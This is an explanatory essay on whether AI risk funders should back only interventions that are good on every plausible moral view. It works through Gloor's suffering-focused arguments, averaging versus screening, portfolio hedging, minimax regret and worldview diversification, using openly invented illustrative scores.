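# The costs and blind spots of seeking morally robust AI interventions

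## What it means for an AI intervention to be morally robust

People who try to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence fund many kinds of interventions, such as research on keeping AI systems under human control, new laws, international agreements, and public reporting of accidents. Most arguments about which ones to fund are about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and whether a project would make it less likely. But two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a project does good, because they disagree about what makes an outcome good. An intervention is morally robust if it is good according to every plausible moral view. Some people who work on AI risk want to limit themselves to such interventions.

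Preventing human extinction from AI looks like the obvious example. It is also one of the most disputed.

### Whether every view favours preventing extinction

The best-known case for preventing extinction starts from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, added up over everyone who ever lives. On this view, a happy life in the distant future adds as much value as a happy life now. Humanity might last for millions of years and settle other planets, and extinction would prevent all the lives in that future. Even a small reduction in the probability of extinction therefore has enormous value.

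People who reject the total view can also favour preventing extinction. Someone who thinks that only scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake could fund a laboratory, but she also has a reason to prevent extinction, because nobody will discover anything after the last person dies. The same reasoning applies to friendship, democracy, worship and almost anything else that a person might value in itself. Preventing extinction is therefore good on all these views, but it should come first only if extinction is fairly likely, fairly soon, and open to influence. The argument also assumes that people want to bring about more of what they value. Someone who believes in keeping promises may think her whole duty is to keep her own, and feel no pull to maximise the number of promises that people keep in the far future.

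The argument fails outright for one value, the absence of suffering, because extinction would not destroy it as it would destroy knowledge.

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, worked out what such views imply for people who want to improve the long-term future. His own label, "downside-focused", is a little wider. It covers anyone whose values, given what we know about the world, mainly recommend making bad things less likely, including people who care most about inequality or violations of rights. Whether a view belongs in that group depends partly on facts, so someone who counts happiness and suffering equally would belong if the future looked bleak enough. Gloor roughly estimates that someone who weighs the two unequally belongs once they think extreme suffering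 matters something like 100 or 1,000 times as much as the best happiness.

A thought experiment illustrates his reasoning. Suppose that in 10% of futures, life continues for ever as it is today, confined to Earth, with poverty, illness and factory farming. In another 10%, an intelligence originating on Earth colonises space and creates suffering on a cosmic scale, with little or no happiness. One project would turn every future of the first kind into a paradise. Another would lower the chance of the second kind by one percentage point. If suffering is what counts, the second project is far better, because a colonised galaxy could hold so many more suffering minds than one planet.

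If humanity goes extinct, nobody from Earth will colonise space, so there is no danger that human activity will fill it with suffering. Suffering elsewhere that a surviving humanity might have relieved would remain, but Gloor gives that possibility little weight because the observable universe appears to be empty. People who hold a suffering-focused view therefore have more to lose than to gain from a large future. If 99% of an astronomically large population is flourishing and 1% is in agony, the total view ranks that future very highly, while a strongly suffering-focused view ranks it well below the present world.

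Gloor is much less sure of the practical implications than this summary might suggest. He guesses that a large pandemic or nuclear war would have a roughly 80 to 93% chance of only delaying space colonisation, since survivors would probably rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would then make colonisation 10 to 20% more likely. He weighs this against the benefits of a world that never collapsed, which would probably be more stable and hold better values when it reached advanced technology. He tentatively concludes that the harm from making colonisation more likely is larger, but adds that the question is hard to assess.

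He makes an exception for AI. A pandemic that killed everyone would stop technological progress, but a superintelligent AI system that killed everyone would continue it. Such a system would probably gather resources and spread through space whatever its goals were. It might also create suffering minds along the way, as parts of its machinery, as characters in simulations of evolutionary history, or as casualties of a conflict with rival systems. Preventing that outcome would therefore prevent suffering as well as death.

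Partial success at alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, could be worse than failure. Gloor's example is a system that tries to make as many happy minds as possible but misunderstands happiness and fills space with minds in bad conditions. A system with a goal unrelated to minds would have no reason to create so many. He rates alignment work as "roughly neutral or slightly positive" when the people doing it pay little attention to the worst failures, and as strongly positive when they guard against them. He rates AI policy work even more favorably, since careful and cooperative development seems good to him from every perspective.

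Defenders of survival have a further reply. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if they conclude that a suffering-focused view is correct, they can decide not to colonise space, or to do it with great care, so survival keeps every choice open. Gloor thinks people give this argument far too much weight. Descendants who reflect carefully and act on their conclusions would already have avoided most of the bad futures. He worries about futures in which events pass a point of no return with nobody careful in charge, leaving no chance to decide later. He grants the argument some force, partly because later generations may find considerations that change the whole question. He also says that suffering-focused altruists should not increase the risk of extinction, and should look for ways of reducing suffering that people with other values can support.

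Some people who do value future happiness hold milder versions of the doubt. In a March 2025 online debate recorded in *Discussion Thread* (2025), one participant judged the value of humanity's survival to be positive "but not robustly so", because the historical record is ambiguous. He called improving the future "more robustly positive", provided that anyone can do it.

### The terms

A moral view is a theory, or a set of values, about which outcomes or acts are better and worse, such as the total view or a conviction that fairness matters more than anything else. Few people are certain of their moral view. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim or a moral view, on a scale from 0 to 1. A donor might have a credence of 0.6 in the total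 view and 0.2 in a suffering-focused one, with the rest spread over views she has thought about less.

The sign of an intervention is whether it is good or bad on balance, according to a given moral view and compared with a given baseline, which is what happens if nobody carries out the intervention. Preventing extinction has a positive sign on the total view and may have a negative one on a suffering-focused view. Either sign could change if the comparison were with a different alternative.

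A robustness screen is a rule that admits only interventions with a positive sign on every moral view that somebody has decided to consult. People also use "robust" more loosely. *Maps, Terrain, and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay that compares moral views to maps of an unknown landscape, describes robust actions as those that lead uphill on many plausible maps, though not necessarily all, and avoid the deep valleys however one scores the terrain. Gloor recommends a portfolio mostly of work that is valuable on several views. This isn't a strict screen either, because he accepts that it can be right to do something that is bad on one plausible view when the benefit on the others is large enough.

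The main alternative to a screen is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of its scores across moral views, weighted by credence in each. This method copies the standard way of handling doubts about facts, in which one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the method under two conditions. The size of a difference between scores must mean something within each moral view, as it does with degrees of temperature, and scores must be comparable across views.

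### The argument for a robustness screen

The case for screening runs from three premises to a recommendation:

1. Nobody knows which moral view is true, and several have serious arguments behind them.
2. Acting on a mistaken view could do grave harm that nobody can later undo.
3. Some interventions are good on all of the plausible views.
4. Therefore people who want to do good with AI should choose among those interventions.

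The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces the idea behind moral robustness to a dispute among seventeenth-century theologians. The Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, held that a person must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents thought an act was permissible if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. A moral robustness screen applies the Jansenist rule to whole projects.

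Some philosophers hold that a person ought to follow the true moral principles whatever her doubts about them, just as the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on her doubts about arithmetic. If they are right, the argument for the screen fails. But a donor has to decide this year with only her uncertain beliefs to go on. The encyclopedia gives a case in which ignoring moral doubts looks reckless. Suppose you think there is a 49% chance that the members of some animal species matter morally, and you can do a person a very slight favour by massively harming those animals. The view you find most probable permits it. Most people would still hold back, and holding back makes sense only if views you think are probably false can count against an act.

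That example supports giving weight to several views, but the argument for a screen in particular is weaker, as a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson helps to show. A doctor can give a patient with a minor skin complaint a drug that will relieve it without curing it. She also has two other drugs, one of which would cure him and the other of which would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the drug that only relieves, though she knows it is not the best of the three. Her reasoning resembles the case for robust interventions, but averaging gives the same answer. If a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, the safe drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others 0. Both methods therefore favour caution when the downside is terrible. A screen goes further, because it excludes an option that is bad on one listed view even when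 the harm is slight and the gain on the other views is huge.

Irreversibility might justify going further. *Maps, Terrain, and Moral Uncertainty* calls irreversible choices one-way doors, and notes that closing off later options counts against a choice even when the next step looks good. Extinction would be irreversible, and so would a future run permanently by AI systems with bad goals, which is the possibility that worries Gloor. A person who avoids every intervention that might help bring about one of these outcomes may leave the other more likely. Irreversibility therefore supports general caution more clearly than it supports staying out of disputed work.

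Whether an intervention is good on all plausible views depends partly on how people carry it out. Gloor asks readers to imagine a future that is close to ideal except that part of the population suffers. Almost everyone would approve of ending the suffering while leaving the rest of that future alone, but very few would approve of ending it by preventing that future altogether. Both remedies could be funded under the same name, even though the first would be good on the total view and the second bad.

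### An illustrative table

The table uses invented numbers to show what a screen does. It scores four interventions on each of four moral views. The interventions are (A) preventing extinction from AI, (B) preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict involving AI, (C) public reporting of AI incidents, meaning accidents and near-accidents, and (D) protections for AI systems that may suffer. On each view, the best of the four scores 100 and leaving the money unspent scores 0.

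| Moral view | A: prevent extinction | B: prevent cruelty and conflict | C: incident reporting | D: protect AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Suffering-focused view | −20 | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Present-people view | 100 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Pro-successor view | −10 | 50 | 5 | 100 |

The present-people row represents the view that only people alive now matter. Extinction would kill them, so A scores 100, and incident reports could make the products they use safer, so C does fairly well. D scores −5 because protections for AI systems might make useful services slower or more expensive without helping anyone alive today. The pro-successor row represents the view that replacing humanity with sufficiently good AI successors would be acceptable or desirable. A scores −10 there because efforts to keep humans alive and in charge might also block such successors. Barnett,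 in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, holds a related position, that AI systems whose goals differ from ours have moral value comparable to that of humans.

The score of −20 for A on the suffering-focused view is harsher than Gloor's verdict on AI, which ranged from about neutral to strongly positive. It fits someone who expects partial successes in alignment to be common and terrible, or who thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely to leave a dead planet than an expanding machine civilisation. A suffering-focused reader who agrees with Gloor about AI should replace it with a small positive number, and A would then pass the first of the tests below.

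If the list consists of the total, suffering-focused and present-people views, A fails the screen because of its score of −20, and D fails because of its score of −5, a much smaller objection. B passes with scores of 30, 100 and 20, and C passes with 10, 5 and 25. Adding the pro-successor view doesn't change which interventions pass, because B and C also have positive scores on it.

Averaging the same illustrative numbers gives a different result from the screen. If each of the first three views has a credence of one third, the expected choiceworthiness of A is (100 − 20 + 100) / 3 = 60. B comes to 50, D to about 23 and C to about 13. The screen excludes A, which has the highest average. It also excludes D but admits C, although D has the higher average.

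### The choice to set every view's best option at 100

Those averages assume that a score of 100 on the total view represents as much value as a score of 100 on the suffering-focused view. Whoever drew up the table chose to make them equal, and someone else might think that more is at stake on one view than on another. If every score in the suffering-focused row were multiplied by 1.5, A would average about 57 and B about 67, so B would come out ahead. Any multiplier above 1.25 reverses the order.

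Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one of the central difficulties of the field. The table's convention resembles a rule proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, under which the gap between the best and worst available options counts as equally large on every view. This gives each view equal influence, but the scale changes whenever the set of options does. Suppose a donor learns of a fifth intervention that is twice as good as A on the total view and worth nothing on the other two. It scores 100 on the total view, and every older score in that row falls by half. A now averages about 43 and B averages 45, so B has overtaken A even though neither intervention has changed. A person who keeps resetting the scale can end up with a series of choices that is worse, on every view she takes seriously, than another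 series she could have made. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* argues that the same problem arises in practice, because small changes to the set of projects under comparison can radically change what a method recommends. It adds that different methods disagree sharply even when they start from the same beliefs and facts.

Other ways of setting the scale also have problems. One could equalise the gap between best and worst over all possible options, which would keep the scale fixed, but on the total view there is no best possible option, because one can always add more happy lives. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalising the variance of each view's scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. This works for some views that have no upper limit, but it requires deciding how much each of infinitely many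 possible options counts towards the spread, and no way of doing so is obviously right. Some views supply no scores at all. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy a moral law and those that violate it, and has no place for the claim that one murder is ten times as wrong as one lie.

The screen avoids much of this because it uses only signs, which don't change when a row is multiplied by a positive number. A person can apply it without deciding how the stakes on the total view compare with the stakes on a suffering-focused one. This is a large practical advantage over averaging, and probably part of why the screen appeals to groups whose members disagree.

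However, the screen depends on where zero is set. Adding 25 to every score in the suffering-focused row, including the score for unspent money, raises all the averages by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, but it also raises A's score in that row to 5. If zero is still the pass mark, A now passes. The table sets zero at unspent money because that is the baseline. A different baseline could change the signs, and so change which interventions count as robust.

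## How much value a robustness requirement gives up

A supporter of the total view who agrees to a robustness screen will often end up funding something other than her first choice. The cost of robustness measures what she gives up. For any moral view, it is

cost of robustness = 1 − (score of the chosen option ÷ score of that view's best option)

where both scores come from the same view. A cost of zero means that no available option does better on that view. A cost of 0.7, or 70%, means that the choice achieves only 30% of the best available result. The cost can exceed 100%, when the chosen option is worse than leaving the money unspent.

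In the illustrative table, the screen leaves B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict) and C (incident reporting). Most people would then choose B, which scores far higher than C on three of the four views and slightly lower on the present-people view. On the total view, the best option is A (preventing extinction), which scores 100 points to B's 30, so choosing B gives up 70% of the value A offers. The loss is 80% on the present-people view and 50% on the pro-successor view. It is zero on the suffering-focused view, where B was already the best option.

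Like the screen, this measure doesn't require comparing stakes between views, because both scores come from the same row. It also depends on where zero is set, as the screen does.

The formula doesn't determine whether a 70% loss on one view is worth accepting to avoid a larger loss on another. Averaging over the first three views favoured A over B, although A's score of −20 on the suffering-focused view is a 120% loss. If the pro-successor view is added and all four views get equal credence, A's average drops from 60 to 42.5 while B's stays at 50, so averaging then favours B, as the screen does.

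### Screening a whole portfolio

Much of the loss comes from testing options one at a time. If a donor with a million dollars gives half to A and half to B, the illustrative scores are 65 on the total view, 40 on the suffering-focused view, 60 on the present-people view and 20 on the pro-successor view. All four are positive, so the mix passes the screen although A alone fails it. The loss falls from 70% to 35% on the total view and from 80% to 40% on the present-people view.

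She can go further by giving A any share *x* of the money below five sixths and B the rest. The mix then scores 100 − 120*x* on the suffering-focused view and 50 − 60*x* on the pro-successor view, both of which are positive. Just under the limit, it scores about 88 on the total view and 87 on the present-people view, so a donor who cares mainly about extinction loses little. The suffering-focused score is barely above zero there, but the mix still passes because the screen requires only a positive score.

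Two options that both fail can even pass when combined. A portfolio of half A and half D (protections for AI systems) scores 57.5, 20, 47.5 and 45. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* makes the general case for testing portfolios, with an example about food. A campaign that raises the price of fish may push shoppers towards chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may do the reverse. Someone who doesn't know how to weigh a fish's suffering against a chicken's cannot be sure that either campaign does good, but running both could reduce consumption of both animals.

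The essay treats the screen as a personal preference and defends a weaker rule as a requirement of rationality, at least for people who judge acts by their outcomes. The weaker rule is never to choose a portfolio when another is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. In the illustrative table, this rule excludes C, incident reporting, which is the least controversial item. Putting a tenth of the money into A and the rest into B scores 37, 88, 28 and 44, while C scores 10, 5, 25 and 5, so a donor who chose C because nobody objected to it would do worse on every view.

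A commenter on the essay objected that if the scores on different views can be added together with fixed weights, any mix with a positive total must contain at least one ingredient with a positive total, so a donor could put all the money into that one. The arithmetic is right. Whatever weights a donor gives the four views, either A or D comes out positive. But which one depends on the weights, and the essay's author replied that hedging is for people who cannot justify any particular set. Anyone willing to average has much less use for a hedge. With equal credence in the first three views, such a person would fund A, and would lose almost two points by adding enough B to satisfy the screen.

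The calculations also assume that the donor can divide her budget, that results grow in proportion to spending, and that one project's effects don't depend on the other's. Results are roughly proportional to spending for small donors. A very large funder usually faces diminishing returns, which reduce the value lost by mixing, because the first half of the money spent on A then produces more than half of A's benefit. Thresholds increase the loss, since half the money needed for a campaign for a new law may produce no law at all. Two projects can also interfere with each other, for instance by lobbying the same legislators for incompatible rules. A legislator voting on a single bill cannot mix at all, so she gives up the full value lost when options are judged one at a time. On some moral theories, a portfolio that includes a violation of a moral rule fails however good the rest of it is.

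The value given up also depends on whose portfolio has to pass the test. If the test applies to the whole AI risk community, a single donor can fund A alone as long as others fund enough of B. But she might also have to fund work she thinks is second-rate, if the community's combined work does harm on some moral view. The essay's author doubts that there is any fundamental reason to decide as a community. If the test applies to each donor separately, many will make hedges that other people's spending already provides.

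### How uneven cost-effectiveness raises the cost

Excluding the best project loses little value when all the available projects are about equally good, but if a few are far better than the rest, excluding those few can lose almost all of the available value.

The best evidence on how much projects differ in cost-effectiveness comes from outside AI. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collected studies that compare many interventions on one measure, such as years of healthy life per dollar. Across the larger datasets, which cover health, social policy, education and climate, the top 2.5% of interventions were about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Picking an intervention at random instead of one from that top group would therefore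 give up about 88 to 95% of the value on average.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap facing a donor who must choose in advance. If a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the results are extremely unequal, but every ticket was worth the same beforehand. Estimates also contain errors, and the interventions at the top of a list tend to be those whose errors made them look better. A World Bank survey estimated that insecticide-treated bed nets prevent the loss of 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, but by 2022 figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6. Allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, more likely towards the lower end. A random pick would then lose, on average, 67 to 90% of the value of the best interventions.

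But a supporter of the total view can still choose the best project that passes the screen. Suppose the screen removes half of a hundred projects for reasons unrelated to their value on the total view. The chance that it removes all of the best three is about one in eight, so at least one of them will usually remain. The loss is large when the best projects on one view are also the ones that other views count as harmful. In the illustrative table, for example, option A, preventing extinction, is both the most valuable on the total view and the most disputed.

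We have little to measure the spread with for AI risk work. Claire Zabel, in a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell*, explained that the field changes too quickly for estimates to stay useful. Research on models' internal workings can come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may be worth far less after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

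*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, an estimate from the same month, tried anyway. It divided the minutes people spent watching each channel by what the channel cost, then adjusted for the audience, how well the message came across, and how closely it matched the evaluator's own values. Good channels came out at about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The creator of one channel rated at 18 objected that better data would give 389, and the two sides did not fully resolve the difference. When a rating can change twentyfold with the inputs, we can learn little from the spread between channels about how much value a robustness requirement gives up. The estimate also depends on a judgment about which outcomes are good, because the adjustment for values runs from −1 to 1. A video that calls for a halt to AI development could have a positive score for one evaluator and a negative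 score for another.

Most funders of AI safety work don't rely on such calculations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they mainly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the record of similar grants. The same profile says that one big success could more than make up for all of a grantmaker's other bets. Manifund, a platform that lets selected people direct grants, gives an example in *When you donate can matter more than where*. It values its 2023 stake in Timaeus, an AI safety research group, at 53 times the original $143,000, and this new value exceeds its whole regranting budget to date. The estimate is Manifund's own and is based on money raised later, which is a poor measure of reduced risk.

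Even if a few grants account for most of the good, funders may not be able to identify them beforehand. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, acknowledges in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that early grants with a high impact "didn't always start off seeming especially propitious". If nobody can predict which projects will do the most good, projects differ less in expected value than in results, and a screen that removes a few of them gives up less than past results suggest. But a screen that removes a whole category, such as all work aimed at preventing extinction, gives up any highly successful projects that category might have produced.

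### When the second-best option is the right one

A loss on every view is sometimes worth accepting. The doctor who prescribed the drug that only relieves her patient faced what philosophers call a Jackson case, in which a person should choose an option she knows is not the best because choosing any other would be unacceptably reckless.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) starts from a well-known example, Miners. A flood is about to reach two mine shafts, and a hundred miners are trapped in one of them. You don't know which, and each is equally likely. If you block the shaft they are in, you save everyone. If you block the other one, all hundred drown. If you do nothing, both shafts partly flood and ten miners die. Doing nothing is certain to be worse than blocking the right shaft, but blocking one at random would kill fifty people on average.

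Their own case, Mining Safari, replaces uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about morality. Ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all the others. If you do nothing, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If you partly block both shafts, debris washes in and kills them all. You give equal credence to the views of two philosophers. Peter Singer holds that all creatures with moral standing have the same status, while Shelly Kagan gives a canary a lower status than a giraffe, assumed in this example to be a quarter of the giraffe's.

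| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Blocking neither shaft is not the best option on either view, but it costs only 20% on each. Choosing one philosopher's favourite would cost 50% on the other's view. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that you should block neither, which is also where representatives of the two views would end up if they bargained. (Counting the survivors gives 18 and 9 for that row rather than the 16 and 8 in the paper, but the conclusion holds either way.)

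Portfolio arithmetic can fail badly, as the last row shows. If mixing worked as it did with A and B, splitting the effort between the two shafts would score 15 and 7.5. Instead, it kills every animal, because the two half-measures interact.

Averaging gives a less stable answer here. If a giraffe's life is worth the same on both views, blocking the canaries' shaft is slightly better on average, by 12.5 to 12 on the paper's figures. If each view's best option is instead scored as 100, blocking neither shaft is better, by 80 to 75.

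A robustness screen also leads to blocking neither shaft, because saving either group completely is worse than the baseline of doing nothing on one of the two views. But the result would be the same if the numbers were very different. Suppose the second shaft holds 35 canaries, and 12 of them still survive if you do nothing. Blocking it then saves 23 more canaries than doing nothing, but six fewer giraffes. This is a gain of 17 on Singer's view and a loss of only a quarter of a point on Kagan's, yet the screen still rules it out.

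The Miners case changes in the same way. If doing nothing would kill 90 of the miners, guessing becomes the better choice, since it kills 50 on average. A rule against any act that might turn out worse than doing nothing would still forbid guessing. The safe option is right in Jackson cases because of how much each option might gain or lose, and such a rule ignores these amounts.

Real programmes differ widely in how much harm they do. Of about 370 American social policies in the data that 80,000 Hours collected, around 70 left people worse off. The median harmful programme did 80 cents of damage for every dollar spent, while the worst 2.5% of them did about $140. A screen rejects both. Its defenders can reply that nobody knows beforehand which kind a new project will be, and that the worst cases are bad enough to justify avoiding all of them. This is a reason to avoid projects that might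 turn out like the worst ones, but it doesn't justify giving up a large benefit to avoid a harm known to be slight.

### Minimax regret as an alternative

Minimax regret takes account of size. An option's regret on a given view is the gap between its score and the best score available. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across all the views is smallest. Unlike a screen, it needs a common scale for the views. In the illustrative table, the best option on each view scores 100, so an option's regret in points equals the percentage of value given up by choosing it.

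On the first three views, the largest regrets are 120 for A, 80 for B, 95 for C and 105 for D, so minimax regret selects B, as the screen did. If the donor can split the money, the rule gives 40% to A and 60% to B. This mix scores 58, 52 and 52 on the three views, so the loss on each is at most 48%. Minimax regret spreads the losses more evenly than the screen, which would have allowed up to five sixths on A, leaving the suffering-focused view with almost nothing.

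The main objection to the rule is that it considers only worst cases and ignores how likely they are. Suppose the donor adds the pro-successor view to her list with a credence of one in a thousand. A credence-weighted average of the scores would hardly change. But minimax regret now recommends about 38% on A, 32% on B and 30% on D, and the largest loss rises to about 57%. The rule would recommend the same split if her credence in the new view were one half. It therefore puts nearly a third of her money into D, which she thinks has almost no chance of being the right priority.

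She could leave out views below some minimum credence, but any cut-off is hard to defend, and a view just above it would have as much influence as the view she finds most convincing. The screen has the same problem, since a small negative score on a barely credible view is enough to exclude an option. Ignoring credences may be reasonable for someone who has no idea how to assign them, but most donors have some idea, and a rule that ignores it will often waste money.

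### Whether robustness favours near-term, measurable work

Another complaint is that requiring robustness favours projects that help people now in measurable ways, because very different moral views are most likely to agree about people who already exist and benefits that are easy to see. The most ambitious projects on the total view depend on claims about the far future that other views dispute.

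The illustrative table partly supports this. People who care mostly about the far future rarely have reason to object to a modest benefit today, so C scores a low but positive 10 on the total view. People who care only about those alive now can object to long-term work that leaves those people worse off, as they do to D. A screen passes any positive score, however small, so minor and harmless projects get through easily. But B also passes, even though preventing future cruelty and conflict is slow and hard to measure.

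When some of the views considered give weight to animals, a robustness requirement may even work against measurable projects. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* predicts that requiring portfolios to be good on every plausible view would move money away from global health and preventing extinction, and towards animals and s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. A health programme with excellent trial data on its benefits to humans could still fail the requirement. People who live longer and earn more may eat more meat, so on a view that gives weight to animals it may be unclear whether the programme does more good than harm.

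The bias is more likely to come from the standard of proof. GiveWell recently made robustness of impact a criterion for its top charities and took deworming off the list, although its model put deworming about level with malaria nets. Most of deworming's expected value came from a small chance that treatment greatly raises people's income later in life. GiveWell was asking for solid evidence of impact, which is different from asking that a project be good on every moral view. The two requirements are easy to confuse, because a donor who wants a project to be good on every view will also want evidence that it is. 80,000 Hours warns that insisting on data can rule out research, advocacy and policy change, which account for many of philanthropy's greatest successes. The estimate for AI safety videos likewise began with videos because their figures were the easiest to get.

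Screening whole portfolios reduces the problem, because a small measurable project can make up for what a speculative one lacks. In the illustrative table, spending four fifths of the money on D (protections for AI systems) and one fifth on C (incident reporting) scores 14, 49, 1 and 81, which is enough to pass the screen.

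## Worldview diversification in AI risk funding

A donor who wants several moral views to influence her giving can divide her budget among them and spend each share according to one view, rather than look for projects that satisfy all of them. Philanthropists call this worldview diversification. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made the idea well known in a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation.

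Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Some of them are moral, and others are about facts or about how to reason when evidence is thin. Two people who both accept the total view can therefore have different worldviews if only one of them distrusts all forecasts about the far future.

### Karnofsky's reasons

His main example compares malaria nets with campaigns to get hens out of cages. GiveWell estimated that nets prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns do the equivalent for a hen for about one cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much. If hens have no experiences that matter morally, the campaigns do no good.

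Averaging across these answers fails because the result depends on the unit of measurement, as Open Philanthropy explained in a 2018 update. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that a hen counts for 1% as much as a human and a 90% chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.1% of a human on average, and the cage campaigns come out ten times as good as nets. Measured in hen lives, a human is worth 100 hens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, and nets come out far better. Karnofsky knew of no clear principle for choosing the unit.

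That doesn't yet justify splitting the money. An investor diversifies partly because losing everything would ruin her, but a charity that backs a mistaken worldview faces nothing comparable, and Karnofsky accepted that philanthropists should be willing to take large risks. If one worldview looked 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it was right would be reason to back it alone. Karnofsky replied that he was more uncertain than this argument assumes. Thoughtful people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it, and he could imagine any of several worldviews looking best after more reflection. All things considered, he thought their expected value was roughly similar.

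He then added diminishing returns, guessing that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder can choose among ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Putting a tenth of the budget into each achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10. Splitting the budget loses its advantage once the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the worldviews are similar in value.

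Another argument treats the worldviews as belonging to different people who will never agree, and who negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows who will end up rich. They might agree that whoever gets most of the money will spend part of it on the causes the others care about most. On Karnofsky's figures, a rich person who kept a tenth of the money for her own cause would still achieve half of what she could with all of it, and each of the others would gain far more than they could alone. A funder who follows this agreement can diversify without deciding how one worldview's achievements compare with another's.

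Diversifying also creates option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. Finding good grants takes staff, contacts and years of experience, so a funder that already works in several fields can expand quickly in whichever one comes to look best. Karnofsky also listed some smaller benefits: lessons carry over between causes, donors with different values find the organisation useful, and varied work helps with recruitment. A funder that backs ten unlikely projects in different fields can also judge its own record better than one that backs a single project and learns nothing if that project fails.

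He thought these reasons applied to large funders but not to someone giving $100,000 a year. Gregory Lewis, commenting in 2019 on *Has your "EA worldview" changed over time?*, objected that hedging is a mistake even for a very large funder. Under standard consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, the aim is for all the world's money to be spent well, whoever spends it. A funder should therefore fill gaps in the total. Coefficient Giving's yearly budget is only about a thousandth of one percent of world output, so on this reasoning it might concentrate its giving as a small donor does. In AI safety, however, it is the largest funder, so its choices largely determine how the field's money is divided.

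### What Coefficient Giving says now

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* keeps most of this reasoning but treats moral disagreement as the most compelling reason to diversify. It argues that some worldviews can't be measured on a common scale because they disagree about what kind of thing matters at all. The organisation therefore sets each worldview's share of funding mainly by how credible it finds that worldview, and accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It acknowledges that the claim about common scales is controversial, and says it might choose differently if one worldview came to seem overwhelmingly better.

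The page lists four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing favours measurable gains, often for very poor people. Global Catastrophic Risk aims to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. Scientific and Technological Progress supports improvements in discovery that build on one another. The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals.

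Coefficient Giving's practice seems to require more comparison between causes than worldview diversification allows. In his 2025 letter, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes a habit of trying to equalise returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in any of its funds. Nobody can check that without some common measure of good. The practice fits the theory only if staff limit these comparisons to causes that can be assessed under a single worldview, and use judgment to divide money between worldviews.

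### How dividing the money differs from a robustness screen

A robustness screen tests whether the whole portfolio, or every project in it, is acceptable under each worldview. Worldview diversification gives each worldview a share of the budget, and the projects funded from one share don't have to be acceptable under the others. Some of the money can therefore go to work that is harmful according to another worldview with its own share.

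Suppose a donor splits her budget equally between a total-view share, which funds A (preventing extinction), and a suffering-focused share, which funds B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict). On the suffering-focused view, using the scores in the illustrative table, spending on B adds 50 points and spending on A takes away 10. A fifth of the suffering-focused share's gain therefore only offsets the loss from the total-view share, leaving a net gain of 40 points.

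Dividing the money can also produce a negative score on one view. If the donor has a credence of 0.9 in the total view and divides her money to match, the same invented scores come to 93 on the total view and −8 on the suffering-focused view. On the suffering-focused view, this split is worse than keeping the money, even though that view has its own budget. A screen applied to the portfolio would rule out the split because it allows at most five sixths of the money to go to A.

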